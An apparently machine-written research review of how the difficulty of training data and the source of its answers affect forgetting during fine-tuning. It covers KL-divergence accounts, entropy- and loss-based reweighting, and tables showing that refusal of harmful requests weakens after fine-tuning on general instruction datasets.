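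Estimating the direction before training may not be enough either. One explanation for the loss of refusal is that a few harmless examples have gradients that conflict with safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* tested this with three sets of harmless examples, taken from the top of a gradient-based ranking, from the bottom, and at random. All three damaged safety to a similar degree. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a possible reason. The formula above treats the slopes as fixed, but they change as the parameters move. Training that starts at right angles to the directions that matter for safety can therefore curve into them. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* found in experiments on a very small language model, Pythia-70M, that curvature can erase fine-tuned behaviour even when the gradients do not conflict.

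The number of steps also matters, because the hypothesis is about models that have gained equally on the new task. In the single-logit example, raising the pass rate by five percentage points requires $\theta$ to rise by 0.75 from a starting rate of 0.9, by 0.20 from 0.5, and by 0.75 from 0.05. Medium problems therefore require the smallest total change for the same gain, even though they produce the largest change per step. An RL run on medium problems could change the model more than a run on easy or hard problems after a fixed number of steps, but less if each run stops at the same gain.

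### Distance from the starting model

A more direct approach is to measure how far training has moved the model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that forgetting follows the KL divergence between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$ on prompts from the new task:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right].$$

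The measure needs no data from the older tasks, which makes it practical for models with too many abilities to list.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small chat model, separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. For each task they ran SFT and RL with many different settings, and compared runs that performed equally well on the new task. RL preserved more of the older abilities, even though the RL runs had no KL penalty. The tests of the language model's older abilities covered common sense, general knowledge, instruction following, programming and resistance to popular misconceptions, but not refusal or abstention.

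To study the cause, the researchers used an image network small enough to train hundreds of times. They first trained it to label both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then only to tell even digits from odd ones. In this second stage, any even label counted as correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd one. Because many sets of labels were correct, SFT could teach an arbitrary set, while RL could settle on the one closest to what the network already produced.

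When Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting of the clothing pictures against KL divergence, the SFT and RL runs fell on the same curve, which explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how far the parameters had moved explained only 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%. The team also ran SFT on the correct labels that were closest to the starting network's predictions. This version forgot even less than RL, which suggests that the final predictions matter more than the choice of algorithm. In the same small network, training steps that caused a larger KL change also tended to point more towards forgetting, so KL divergence may partly reflect the direction of the steps as well as how far the predictions moved.

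Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the advantage of RL to on-policy data, which are answers the current model has just produced. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to eight billion parameters. After SFT on answers from a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B lost between 27.8 and 38.5 points on other tasks, depending on which task it was trained on. After GRPO it lost at most 3.4 points. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference in most cases. These losses are averages over two safety tests and tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they do not isolate refusal.

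One result from Chen and colleagues counts against the idea that easy data is automatically safe. They sampled five answers per prompt from the starting model and used all the correct ones for SFT, so the dataset contained more answers to prompts the model found easy. Although the data leaned towards easy prompts and the model had written all the answers itself, Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training on general-knowledge questions this way. The high learning rate probably contributed. Generating new answers at the start of each epoch largely prevented the forgetting in the Qwen models they tested.

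KL divergence also predicted forgetting less well in this study, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and tasks. GRPO had both the smallest divergence and the least forgetting, but among the SFT runs, a smaller divergence did not always mean less forgetting. When Llama-3.2-1B was trained on a larger model's answers to general-knowledge questions, the divergence was 48.4 and the model lost 28.9 points. When it was trained on its own answers, the divergence was 39.3 but it lost 34.6 points.

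Other studies have also found exceptions. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that greater divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, though each correlation rests on only six runs. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) describe an RL model that forgot less than an SFT model despite a larger divergence. They suggest that RL preserved more of the attention heads (components of the network) that the starting model relied on. However, they define divergence on the older tasks, so their result does not directly test Shenfeld and colleagues' measure.

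*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that KL divergence measured on an old task limits how much performance on that task can fall. Keeping the divergence small on a new task gives similar protection only if the new prompts resemble the old ones. Mathematics problems are very different from harmful requests, so a small divergence on mathematics does not guarantee that the model still refuses those requests.

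### How far the model must move to learn

If KL divergence does predict forgetting, learning to answer harder problems correctly every time should cause more forgetting, because the model has to move further from where it started. Shenfeld and colleagues show that a model with pass rate $p$ on a problem must move by a KL divergence of at least $-\ln p$ to do this. That minimum is 0.11 for a pass rate of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5 and 3.00 for 0.05. The calculation uses KL divergence in the reverse direction, which predicted forgetting almost as well as the forward direction in the small network ($R^2 = 0.93$).

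The order changes if each model only has to make the same gain. The least divergence needed to raise the pass rate from $p$ to $p+g$ is

$$(p+g)\ln\frac{p+g}{p} + (1-p-g)\ln\frac{1-p-g}{1-p} \;\approx\; \frac{g^2}{2p(1-p)}.$$

For a gain of five percentage points, this comes to 0.017 from a pass rate of 0.9, 0.005 from 0.5 and 0.021 from 0.05. Medium problems therefore require about a quarter of the movement that hard ones do. This is probably the best theoretical argument for the hypothesis, but it gives only the smallest possible movement for one problem considered alone. Real training may move the model much further, especially SFT on answers from another source, and training on one problem also changes the pass rates of others.

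A KL penalty in RL changes how difficulty affects the distance a model moves. In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) derive how far the ideal model under a penalty of strength $\beta$ would lie from the starting model. The exact distance is $\ln(1-p+pe^{1/\beta}) - p/\beta$, where $p$ is the pass rate. They simplify it to $p(1-p)/2\beta^2$, which is largest at a pass rate of 0.5. They present this expression as a lower bound, but the bound fails for pass rates of 0.5 and above, and the expression is a good approximation only when the penalty is strong. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value Chen and colleagues used, the exact distances are 1.9 for a pass rate of 0.9, 9.3 for 0.5 and 16.0 for 0.05. Under a weak penalty, hard problems would therefore move the model furthest if training could reach the ideal model, even though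 they produce few useful updates during training.

### Confident conflicts

An average pass rate or loss also doesn't show what the model would have answered instead. Diao and colleagues define a "confident conflict" as a target token to which the model gives a low probability while being confident about another token. They give the example of a picture of a ball labelled "truncated icosahedron". The model already has a firm and reasonable answer, and training forces it to replace it.

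To separate such cases from ordinary uncertainty, they use entropy, $H = -\sum_v \pi_v \ln \pi_v$, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. Take two target tokens that both have a probability of 0.05. Both have a loss of 3.0, and SFT pushes both of their logits up by 0.95. In one case the other 0.95 is spread evenly over 19 alternatives, so the entropy is

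$$-20 \times 0.05 \ln 0.05 = \ln 20 \approx 3.00.$$

In the other case a single rival token holds the whole 0.95, and the entropy is

$$-0.05\ln 0.05 - 0.95\ln 0.95 \approx 0.20.$$

Training pushes a single strong rival's logit down by 0.95, but pushes each of 19 weak rivals down by only 0.05. The gradient on the logits has length 1.34 for the confident conflict and 0.97 for the uncertain token.

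Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning (EAFT) multiplies each token's loss by its entropy, calculated over the 20 most probable tokens and divided by $\ln 20$. The uncertain token gets a weight of 1, so its loss is unchanged. The confident conflict gets a weight of 0.07, which reduces its upward push from 0.95 to about 0.06.

In a pilot experiment, Diao and colleagues ignored every token that was in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy, which nearly eliminated forgetting on their tests. They then compared EAFT with ordinary SFT on several models and subjects, averaging three runs of each. The mathematics answers came from a larger model, and the team kept only the correct ones, so wrong answers cannot explain the forgetting in the mathematics runs.

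| Model and new task | New-task score: SFT / EAFT | Points lost on older abilities: SFT / EAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, mathematics | 69.4 / 69.3 | 4.6 / 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, mathematics | 66.5 / 65.5 | 3.2 / 1.1 |
| GLM4-9B, mathematics | 40.1 / 39.4 | 6.0 / 3.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, medicine | 73.6 / 73.7 | 4.8 / 1.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, tool use | 61.4 / 60.8 | 6.3 / 3.6 |

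Models trained with EAFT learned the new task almost as well as those trained with SFT, and forgot less in every case. In the mathematics runs, EAFT also preserved more of the older abilities than giving easy samples more weight did. The scores on the new task are so close that a difference in learning is unlikely to explain the difference in forgetting. The older abilities tested were general knowledge, instruction following and working out what Chinese pronouns refer to, so the effect on refusal and abstention is unknown.

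EAFT protects whatever the model is confident about, including its mistakes, as Diao and colleagues acknowledge. This matters for honesty because EAFT would weaken training meant to correct a model that confidently invents answers when it should abstain.

A question's difficulty does not reliably predict how many confident conflicts its training example contains. An easy problem can contain many if its written solution differs from the model's own, while a hard problem may contain few because the model is unsure at almost every step. The account then predicts more forgetting from the easy problem.

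### Predictions for easy, medium and hard data

The accounts' answers differ partly because the accounts hold different factors constant. The table assumes that the examples differ only in difficulty and overlap equally with the model's safety behaviour.

| Account and comparison | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the SFT push, equal number of steps | Least forgetting | More | Most |
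| Reward variance in RL, equal number of steps | Little | Most | Little, because most groups produce no update |
| KL divergence, equal gain on the new task | More | Least | More |
| KL divergence, training until every problem is solved | Least | More | Most |
| Confident conflicts | Little if the target resembles the model's own answer | Depends on the target | Severe only if the target contradicts a confident answer |

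The theory predicts an advantage for medium data only when the groups are compared at equal gain. An experiment that trains on each group for the same number of steps could find the opposite without contradicting that prediction.

Starting accuracy can also be a poor guide to forgetting. *CFA* (2026) used RL to train Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that takes images as well as text, on several tasks. The model began with nearly the same accuracy on a navigation task (27.6%) and a puzzle task (27.5%). Training on navigation raised its accuracy on that task to 93.4% and lowered its score on any older test by at most 2.2 points. When the model was trained on the puzzles or on a medical task without extra protection against forgetting, its largest drop on an older test was between 25.0 and 38.9 points. *CFA* attributes part of this difference to lucky guesses, which can give two tasks the same raw accuracy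 even when the model is better at one of them. A test of the hypothesis should therefore correct pass rates for guessing, particularly on multiple-choice questions.

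## Experiments that train on easy, medium or hard data and test older abilities

Lu and colleagues ran the closest existing experiment to the one the hypothesis needs, training separate copies of the same model on easy, medium and hard examples. Hard examples caused nearly all the damage to performance on unfamiliar images. Easy and medium examples left it roughly unchanged, but of the two, only medium examples taught the model much. Most experiments on language models have instead reduced the influence of hard examples, or of hard words within them, and checked what the model kept. Among the studies below, one tested refusal and none tested abstention.

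### Separate training on easy, medium and hard examples

Lu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an image-and-text model, on two tasks. One task was naming the object in a photograph, using 100 pictures from each of 100 ImageNet categories. The other was locating an object from a written description, using 10,000 examples from the RefCOCO collection. They first trained each model briefly on 400 random examples to produce a starting model. They then sampled eight answers from the starting model for each remaining example, sorted the examples into groups based on those answers, and trained a separate copy of the starting model on each group for 100 steps of 16 examples.

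The table shows the change in accuracy from the starting model, in percentage points. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of objects, and ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that image models often misclassify. Ref-L4 and Lisa test the locating task with pictures and descriptions unlike those in RefCOCO.

| Model and training group | ImageNet (trained) | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | RefCOCO (trained) | Ref-L4 | Lisa |
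|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, easy | −0.42 | −0.51 | +1.36 | +0.73 | +0.97 | −0.06 |
| 3B, medium | +3.74 | −1.38 | +1.00 | +1.01 | +0.16 | −0.12 |
| 3B, hard | +4.54 | −9.34 | −5.04 | −0.19 | −1.34 | −3.50 |
| 7B, easy | +0.96 | +2.05 | +1.03 | +0.98 | +1.48 | +1.57 |
| 7B, medium | +7.26 | +1.35 | +1.36 | +2.01 | +2.07 | +1.14 |
| 7B, hard | +7.08 | −14.07 | −6.20 | +1.50 | +0.43 | −0.97 |

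On the unfamiliar tests, the medium group beat the hard group in all eight comparisons. The easy group beat the medium group in six of the eight, each time by less than a point. The results therefore support only half of the hypothesis, that medium data is safer than hard data.

The larger model's results on the photograph task support that half unusually well. The medium and hard copies gained almost the same amount on that task, so the comparison happens to meet the equal-gain condition, and extra learning cannot explain the 15-point gap between them on artistic renditions. The easy copy may have done well on unfamiliar images only because training hardly changed it.

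Lu and colleagues then left some examples out of the full dataset, which they call difficulty-curated SFT. One version keeps only the medium examples, and the other drops only the hard ones. Every run lasted 600 steps. The table gives percentage accuracy on the photograph task for the larger Qwen model and for MiniCPM-V-4, a model from another developer.

| Model and training data | ImageNet (trained) | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
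|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, before training | 78.3 | 57.3 | 41.1 |
| Qwen 7B, all examples | 93.7 | 49.6 | 39.1 |
| Qwen 7B, medium only | 92.2 | 55.8 | 42.5 |
| Qwen 7B, easy and medium | 91.4 | 55.9 | 44.6 |
| MiniCPM, all examples | 89.3 | 48.6 | 29.6 |
| MiniCPM, medium only | 89.3 | 59.7 | 31.5 |
| MiniCPM, easy and medium | 84.2 | 60.9 | 31.7 |

Dropping the hard examples protected performance on unfamiliar images in both models, whether or not the easy examples were kept. Across all four unfamiliar tests, the larger Qwen model averaged 60.4% with medium examples only and 61.1% with easy and medium ones. (The paper reports 62.10% for the latter, but the four scores it lists average 61.10%.) The reason to drop the easy examples as well is performance on the trained task. With MiniCPM, keeping them lowered that score by five points, presumably because they used up training steps without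 adding much.

Training only on medium examples did not fully preserve older abilities under every training method. Most of these experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. When Lu and colleagues trained all the parameters of the larger model, its ImageNet-R accuracy fell to 28.4% with all examples. With medium examples only, it fell to about 47%, about ten points below the starting model.

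Hard examples made up 13.5% of the photograph dataset, but a mixture with even 5% hard examples scored 3.74 points lower on ImageNet-R than one with none. Hard examples also produced larger gradients throughout training, as the theory of SFT predicts. Lu and colleagues suggest that these large updates fit the model to noisy or ambiguous patterns.

The scoring rule may also have contributed. An answer counted as correct only if it matched ImageNet's label exactly, so a picture could be "hard" because the model always used a different but sensible word for the object. Training on that picture would replace a confident answer, and Diao and colleagues linked this kind of conflict to forgetting. The damage would then come more from disputed labels than from difficult pictures.

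Testing a model on unfamiliar images is also a poor substitute for testing it on an earlier task. Naming the object in a drawing takes the same skill as naming it in a photograph, so training on photographs affects that skill directly. Refusing a harmful request is a different behaviour, learned from different data, and training on photographs could leave it unchanged or damage it through a different mechanism.

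### Giving easy examples more weight

Sanyal and colleagues did test earlier abilities, but they did not divide their data into groups. They kept every example and multiplied its loss by a fixed weight,

$$w_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\ell_i}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the example's loss under the starting model and $\tau$ is the median of those losses. An example with almost no loss gets a weight near 1. One with the median loss gets 0.37, and one with five times the median gets less than 0.01. This formula gives the best compromise between two aims, favouring low-loss examples and spreading the weight over many of them.

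They explain the effect with a model simple enough to solve exactly. It predicts a number by multiplying its inputs by a list of parameters. Let $\theta_{\text{old}}$ be the right parameters for the old task, $\theta_{\text{new}}$ those for the new one, and $e$ the difference between them. The old model's error on a new example $x$ is $\langle e, x\rangle$, so the examples that lose most weight are those on which the two tasks disagree most. In the simplest case, where the inputs vary equally and independently in all directions, the parameters after $K$ steps are

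$$\theta_K = \theta_{\text{new}} + (1-\mu^2)^K e, \qquad \mu^2 = \frac{\tau}{\tau + 2\lVert e\rVert^2}.$$

If $\tau$ equals $2\lVert e\rVert^2$, then $\mu^2$ is one half, and each step covers half the remaining distance to the new solution. Unweighted training with a comparable learning rate reaches it in one step. The weights therefore delay forgetting but don't prevent it, and the old task benefits only if training stops partway. In this case the method is equivalent to averaging the old and new parameters. With correlated inputs the path is slightly different.

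The compromise worked well in practice for language models. Sanyal and colleagues trained two small pre-trained models on 395,000 mathematics examples and measured their accuracy on mathematics and three older abilities.

| Model and method | Common sense | General knowledge | Programming | Mathematics (trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, before training | 57.2 | 49.6 | 28.4 | 24.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ordinary SFT | 55.1 | 45.6 | 16.8 | 63.4 |
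| Gemma 2 2B, easy-sample weighting | 57.6 | 49.3 | 26.8 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before training | 54.5 | 54.3 | 38.0 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary SFT | 50.7 | 45.3 | 17.8 | 67.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, easy-sample weighting | 54.3 | 51.9 | 36.0 | 65.6 |

The weighted copies learned nearly as much mathematics as the ordinary ones, falling short by 0.8 and 1.4 points out of a gain of about 40. This is close to a comparison at equal gain, and it favours easy data. However, "easy" here means low loss. Both models initially solved only about a quarter of the test problems, so many low-loss examples must have been problems they could not reliably solve. A good share of this "easy" data might count as medium or hard if judged by pass rate.

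Sanyal and colleagues also tried a method that ignores difficulty and penalises moving the parameters away from their starting values. With Llama 3.2 3B, this recovered 8.2 points on the older abilities, compared with 9.5 for easy-sample weighting, and lowered the mathematics score by only 0.08 points. Much of the benefit of easy examples may therefore come from making the model change less.

Easy-sample weighting reduced performance on new tasks more in image networks. Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned a network called ResNet-50 on six new datasets, with a separate run for each. On average, it kept 76.1% accuracy on its original task with the weighting and 36.9% without it, compared with 79.0% before fine-tuning. But its average accuracy on the new tasks was 5.5 points lower with the weighting. None of these models was a chat assistant trained to refuse.

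### Masking or down-weighting hard tokens

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to single tokens in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*. They started from the observation that models forget less when they train on answers they wrote themselves. Models can predict the tokens in such answers easily. On a set of programming exercises, the human solutions had an average perplexity of 4.83 for Llama 3 8B Instruct, while the model's own correct solutions averaged 1.16.

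To test whether the surprising tokens were responsible, Wu and colleagues kept the human solutions but excluded from the loss every token with a perplexity above 2.5 (a probability below 0.4), roughly a quarter of the tokens. The table gives changes relative to the starting model, so a fall from 50% to 40% appears as −20%.

| Model and new task | Ordinary SFT: new task / older abilities | Masked SFT: new task / older abilities |
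|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, programming | −21.8% / −38.2% | 0.0% / +0.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, mathematics | −22.8% / −36.7% | +7.8% / −2.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, programming | −2.2% / −34.7% | +3.2% / −0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | −17.8% / −14.1% | +6.4% / −0.3% |

Masking doesn't seem to hurt performance on the new task, but the comparison with ordinary training exaggerates its advantage. Ordinary training made every model worse at the task it was supposed to teach, which suggests badly chosen settings. When Wu and colleagues cut the learning rate for Llama 3 8B from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷, ordinary training on programming gained 1.3% and lost only 1.6% on older abilities. Masking still did better, gaining 2.2% on programming and 1.4% on older abilities, but the difference was now small. In the first row of the table, the masked model kept its older abilities but did not improve on the new task.

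A control experiment also weakens the explanation. With Gemma 2 2B and the programming task, masking a random quarter of the tokens reduced the loss of older abilities from 38.2% to 8.6%, and masking the easiest quarter reduced it to 7.9%. Masking the hardest tokens eliminated the loss, but most of the protection in this case came from masking tokens, regardless of which ones.

There is some evidence that hard tokens do harm beyond making the model change more. Wu and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3 8B on the unmasked programming solutions, using settings that limited the change in parameters to about the same amount as with masking. These copies still lost between 3.5% and 11.2% on older abilities, whereas the masked copy gained 1.9%.

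Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, reduce the influence of hard tokens gradually. Their method, token-adaptive loss reweighting, multiplies the loss of each token by

$$w_t = p_t^{1/\tau},$$

where $p_t$ is the token's current probability and $\tau$ is the median loss in the batch. If $\tau$ is 0.5, a token with probability 0.9 gets a weight of 0.81 and one with probability 0.05 gets 0.0025, although a minimum weight stops any token from disappearing. With $\tau$ equal to 1, the weight is the one that dynamic fine-tuning uses. Training recalculates the weights at every step, so a token counts for more as the model learns it.

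Lin and colleagues compared this method with several others on MedCalc, a set of medical calculations based on patient notes. They trained three models of three to four billion parameters at two learning rates, and tested instruction following, mathematics and programming as older abilities. The table gives average scores in per cent. Parameter averaging blends the parameters of the starting and trained models.

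| Method | Low rate (10⁻⁶): new task / older abilities | Higher rate (5 × 10⁻⁶): new task / older abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 53.4 / 69.2 | 55.8 / 38.1 |
| Easy-sample weighting | 46.9 / 69.2 | 55.3 / 45.0 |
| Token-adaptive weighting | 50.1 / 71.7 | 54.2 / 50.2 |
| Parameter averaging | 19.8 / 72.7 | 40.1 / 64.4 |

At the higher learning rate, token-adaptive weighting preserved 12.1 points on older abilities but lowered the new-task score by 1.7 points. Easy-sample weighting preserved 6.9 points and lowered the new-task score by about half a point. Lowering the learning rate, without regard to difficulty, preserved 31.2 points and lowered the new-task score by 2.4. At the low rate, there was little forgetting left to prevent. Token-adaptive weighting then preserved 2.5 points but lowered the new-task score by 3.3, and easy-sample weighting preserved nothing and lowered it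 by 6.5. In these results, difficulty matters most when the learning rate is too high, and a developer who already uses a low rate may gain little from sorting data by difficulty.

The two factors are connected in Lin and colleagues' theory. For a fixed improvement $\Delta$ on the new task, they derive an upper limit on the damage to older data,

$$\text{damage} \le k_1 \Delta + k_2 \Delta^2 \lambda,$$

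where $\lambda$ is the size of each update and the constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ grow with how strongly hard tokens push the model. They also show that the largest safe update is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the number of hard tokens in an average example. Four times as many hard tokens would halve it. This fits their finding that a model trained on product labels alone tolerated a higher learning rate than one trained on labels with written reasoning. The theory gives only a limit on the damage, however, and real damage could be far below it.

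Results about tokens are hard to turn into advice about questions. Before training, the models did badly on MedCalc, yet they gave most tokens in its worked solutions a probability near 1. The few hard tokens were often specialist facts, such as a conversion factor between drug doses. The worked solution to a question the model never answers correctly can therefore consist almost entirely of easy tokens, and the hard ones may be what the model needs to learn. Masking hard tokens differs from removing hard questions, and neither method shows whether medium questions are best.

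### The best difficulty depends on the size of the dataset

No single level of difficulty is always best, even for learning the new task. In *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) split three datasets into thirds by the length of the worked solutions, their measure of difficulty. They trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on each third. On one mathematics dataset, the medium third gave the best accuracy, at 68.3%, compared with 61.1% for the easy third and 61.7% for the hard third. On another, the easy third was best, at 71.7%, compared with 70.1% for medium and 69.0% for hard. On a science dataset, the easy and medium thirds gave similar accuracy, at 53.4% and 53.0%, while the hard third gave much lower accuracy, at 41.2%.

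Dataset size explains part of this disagreement. Liu and colleagues divided a large mathematics collection into seven bands by solution length, as a measure of difficulty, and trained on between 1,000 and 128,000 examples from each. For each number of examples, accuracy rose with difficulty to a peak and then fell, and the peak moved towards harder data as the number grew. The result held for other measures of difficulty. The best examples had a starting loss between 0.6 and 0.8 when the dataset was small and between 1.2 and 1.4 when it was large. When the researchers sorted problems by how often a much larger model failed to solve them, the best failure rate rose from below 25% to between 25% and 50% as the dataset grew.

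Their explanation is that two sources of error pull in opposite directions. Training on easy problems leaves a mismatch with harder test problems, and more data does not remove it. Training on hard problems reduces the mismatch but may require a larger change to the model, which a small dataset cannot guide reliably. In the limit they derive, this second error grows roughly with

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{train}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{pre}})}{n}},$$

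where $n$ is the number of examples and the KL divergence compares possible parameter values after and before training. If harder data made the divergence four times as large, four times as many examples would bring the term back to where it was. The formula does not prove that harder data requires a larger change. Liu and colleagues offer that as an interpretation.

One experiment by Liu and colleagues bears on forgetting. They generated artificial arithmetic problems, using the number of operations to set the difficulty exactly, and taught a model to solve problems with two to eight operations. They then trained copies of the model, each on a single level of difficulty, and tested them on problems with two to twenty operations. With few examples, training on very hard problems lowered accuracy at every level, including the levels the model had already learned. The copies had fitted their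 training data, so Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to poor generalisation that caused the loss of earlier abilities. With more examples, training on hard problems began to improve accuracy on hard problems.

Lu and colleagues' three-way comparison used only 1,600 examples per run, and Liu and colleagues' results raise the possibility that hard data would do less harm in a larger run. A bigger experiment by Lu and colleagues gives mixed evidence on this. Training only on medium examples beat training on everything, both with the original 10,000 photographs and with 100,000. With the larger dataset, the advantage on ImageNet-R grew from 5.9 to 10.8 points for the smaller model but shrank from 6.2 to 3.8 points for the larger one.

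The best dataset for the new task may not be the best for keeping old behaviour. If harder examples work better in larger datasets, a developer with plenty of data has a reason to move away from medium difficulty. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy on mathematics and science, so their results cannot show how that move would affect refusal or honesty.

### The source and number of answers

Difficulty may also matter less than the source and number of the answers. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on correct solutions to mathematics problems and tested it on twelve kinds of general reasoning. Some solutions came from a stronger model, Qwen3-14B, and others from a copy of Qwen2.5-7B already trained with RL. Although the two sets covered nearly the same problems, the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and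 reasoning, rose from 9.2% to 19.4% after training on the RL-trained copy's solutions but fell to 1.1% after training on Qwen3-14B's instead. Guessing on a multiple-choice test would score well above 1.1%, so the model had probably stopped giving its answers in the expected form. The best average came from a mixture of 70% solutions from the RL-trained copy and 30% from Qwen3-14B.

The number of answers had a large effect too. RL had used eight attempts at each problem, whereas the SFT dataset contained one correct solution. Hou and colleagues built three more datasets to narrow this gap:

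- about 10,000 solutions, one for each problem that the model had solved at least once during RL
- about 39,000 correct solutions, matching the number of successes on each problem during RL
- about 138,000 solutions, matching all the attempts, of which about 98,000 were wrong

The smallest of these datasets effectively tests the effect of difficulty, because it leaves out problems the model never solved. Removing them left mathematics scores about the same and improved general reasoning, which agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding about hard examples. Adding more correct solutions brought a much larger improvement, but it changed the difficulty of the data as well as its size. Each problem now appeared once for every time the model solved it, so the dataset leaned towards easy problems.

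The result for the largest dataset is harder to reconcile with the idea that hard problems are harmful in themselves. At eight attempts each, the 10,000 solvable problems can account for at most 80,000 of its solutions, so the other 58,000 or so must be failed attempts at problems the model never solved. Adding them further improved general reasoning, to about the level that RL reached. Hou and colleagues suggest that failed attempts still contain useful steps. Hard problems may therefore do harm mainly when they come with answers the model would not have produced, though this experiment changed too many things at once to prove it.

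A dataset in which most final answers are wrong looks risky for honesty, because it trains a model to answer confidently when it should abstain. Hou and colleagues did not test this. They measured improvement on other reasoning tasks, and a model can improve on those while losing an older habit such as refusal.

### The one test of refusal

In a small test of refusal, Wu and colleagues gave their models about 500 plainly harmful instructions before and after training on 374 programming exercises, and GPT-4.1 judged the replies. Gemma 2 2B refused 98.5% of the instructions before training, 98.8% after ordinary training and 98.7% after training with hard tokens masked. Llama 3 8B refused 97.7% before training, and training changed that very little. Wu and colleagues conclude that learning to program does not affect how a model responds to unsafe requests, even when it forgets much else.

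The models in this test may not have forgotten much else. The ordinarily trained copies lost an average of 1.7% and 1.6% on older abilities, compared with more than 34% in the main programming experiment. These copies were probably trained at a gentler setting. The result also cannot separate the effects of hard and easy tokens, because refusal barely changed with or without masking. An experiment to show whether masking protects refusal would have to start from training that damages it, such as training on the 100 Alpaca examples in *When Safety Routing Breaks*.

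Fraser and colleagues' experiment with rewritten answers comes closer to that, because training on the original answers did weaken refusal, and training on the model's own answers weakened it far less. Wu and colleagues' measurements suggest that a model's own answers contain few hard tokens, but they also differ from human answers in style, length and content.

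## Comparisons of harmless datasets by their effect on refusal

The experiments that varied difficulty barely changed refusal. Comparisons between whole datasets are more informative because the damage to refusal is often large. Training on general instructions with free-form answers usually weakens refusal, while training on questions with one right answer usually doesn't. Nobody has shown that difficulty causes this difference, and unfamiliar answers are a more likely cause.

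### Instructions against questions with one right answer

In *Do as I do (Safely)*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) distinguish instruction-following data from task-specific data, which has clear correct answers. Cao and colleagues used the same split when they compared 138 fine-tuned models, in the study that the bank-robbery example came from. Their instruction-following datasets were Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca, which contains programming instructions. Their task-specific datasets were GSM8K and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

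They trained seven chat models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on each dataset with LoRA, using three random seeds for each, which gave 105 fine-tuned models. Another 15 came from a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. They made the last 18 by training all the parameters of two of the models on the instruction-style sets. Each fine-tuned model then answered 288 harmful requests, and a language model judged the answers. A second judge from another developer agreed with it on 98.7% of the answers from the seven main models and their LoRA copies.

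The table gives harmful compliance in per cent, with the range over the three seeds.

| Model | Before | Alpaca | Dolly | Code-Alpaca | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 34.4–59.0 | 34.0–57.6 | 35.8–42.7 | 0.3 | 1.0–1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 24.7–26.4 | 24.7–32.3 | 23.3–33.7 | 2.8–3.5 | 1.4–3.8 |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3 | 63.5–67.7 | 46.2–51.7 | 77.4–91.7 | 21.9–25.0 | 22.6–28.1 |
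| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3 | 18.1–23.6 | 9.7–18.1 | 13.9–15.3 | 4.5–5.9 | 1.7–4.2 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0 | 19.4–29.2 | 29.2–47.6 | 6.9–11.8 | 24.3–35.8 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4 | 16.3–24.0 | 11.1–19.1 | 10.1–35.8 | 0.7–1.7 | 1.0–1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1 | 13.2–21.9 | 16.3–21.9 | 13.9–16.7 | 0.3–1.0 | 0.3–0.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 0.7 | 16.7–21.9 | 11.1–17.4 | 18.1–20.5 | 1.0–2.1 | 0.3–2.8 |

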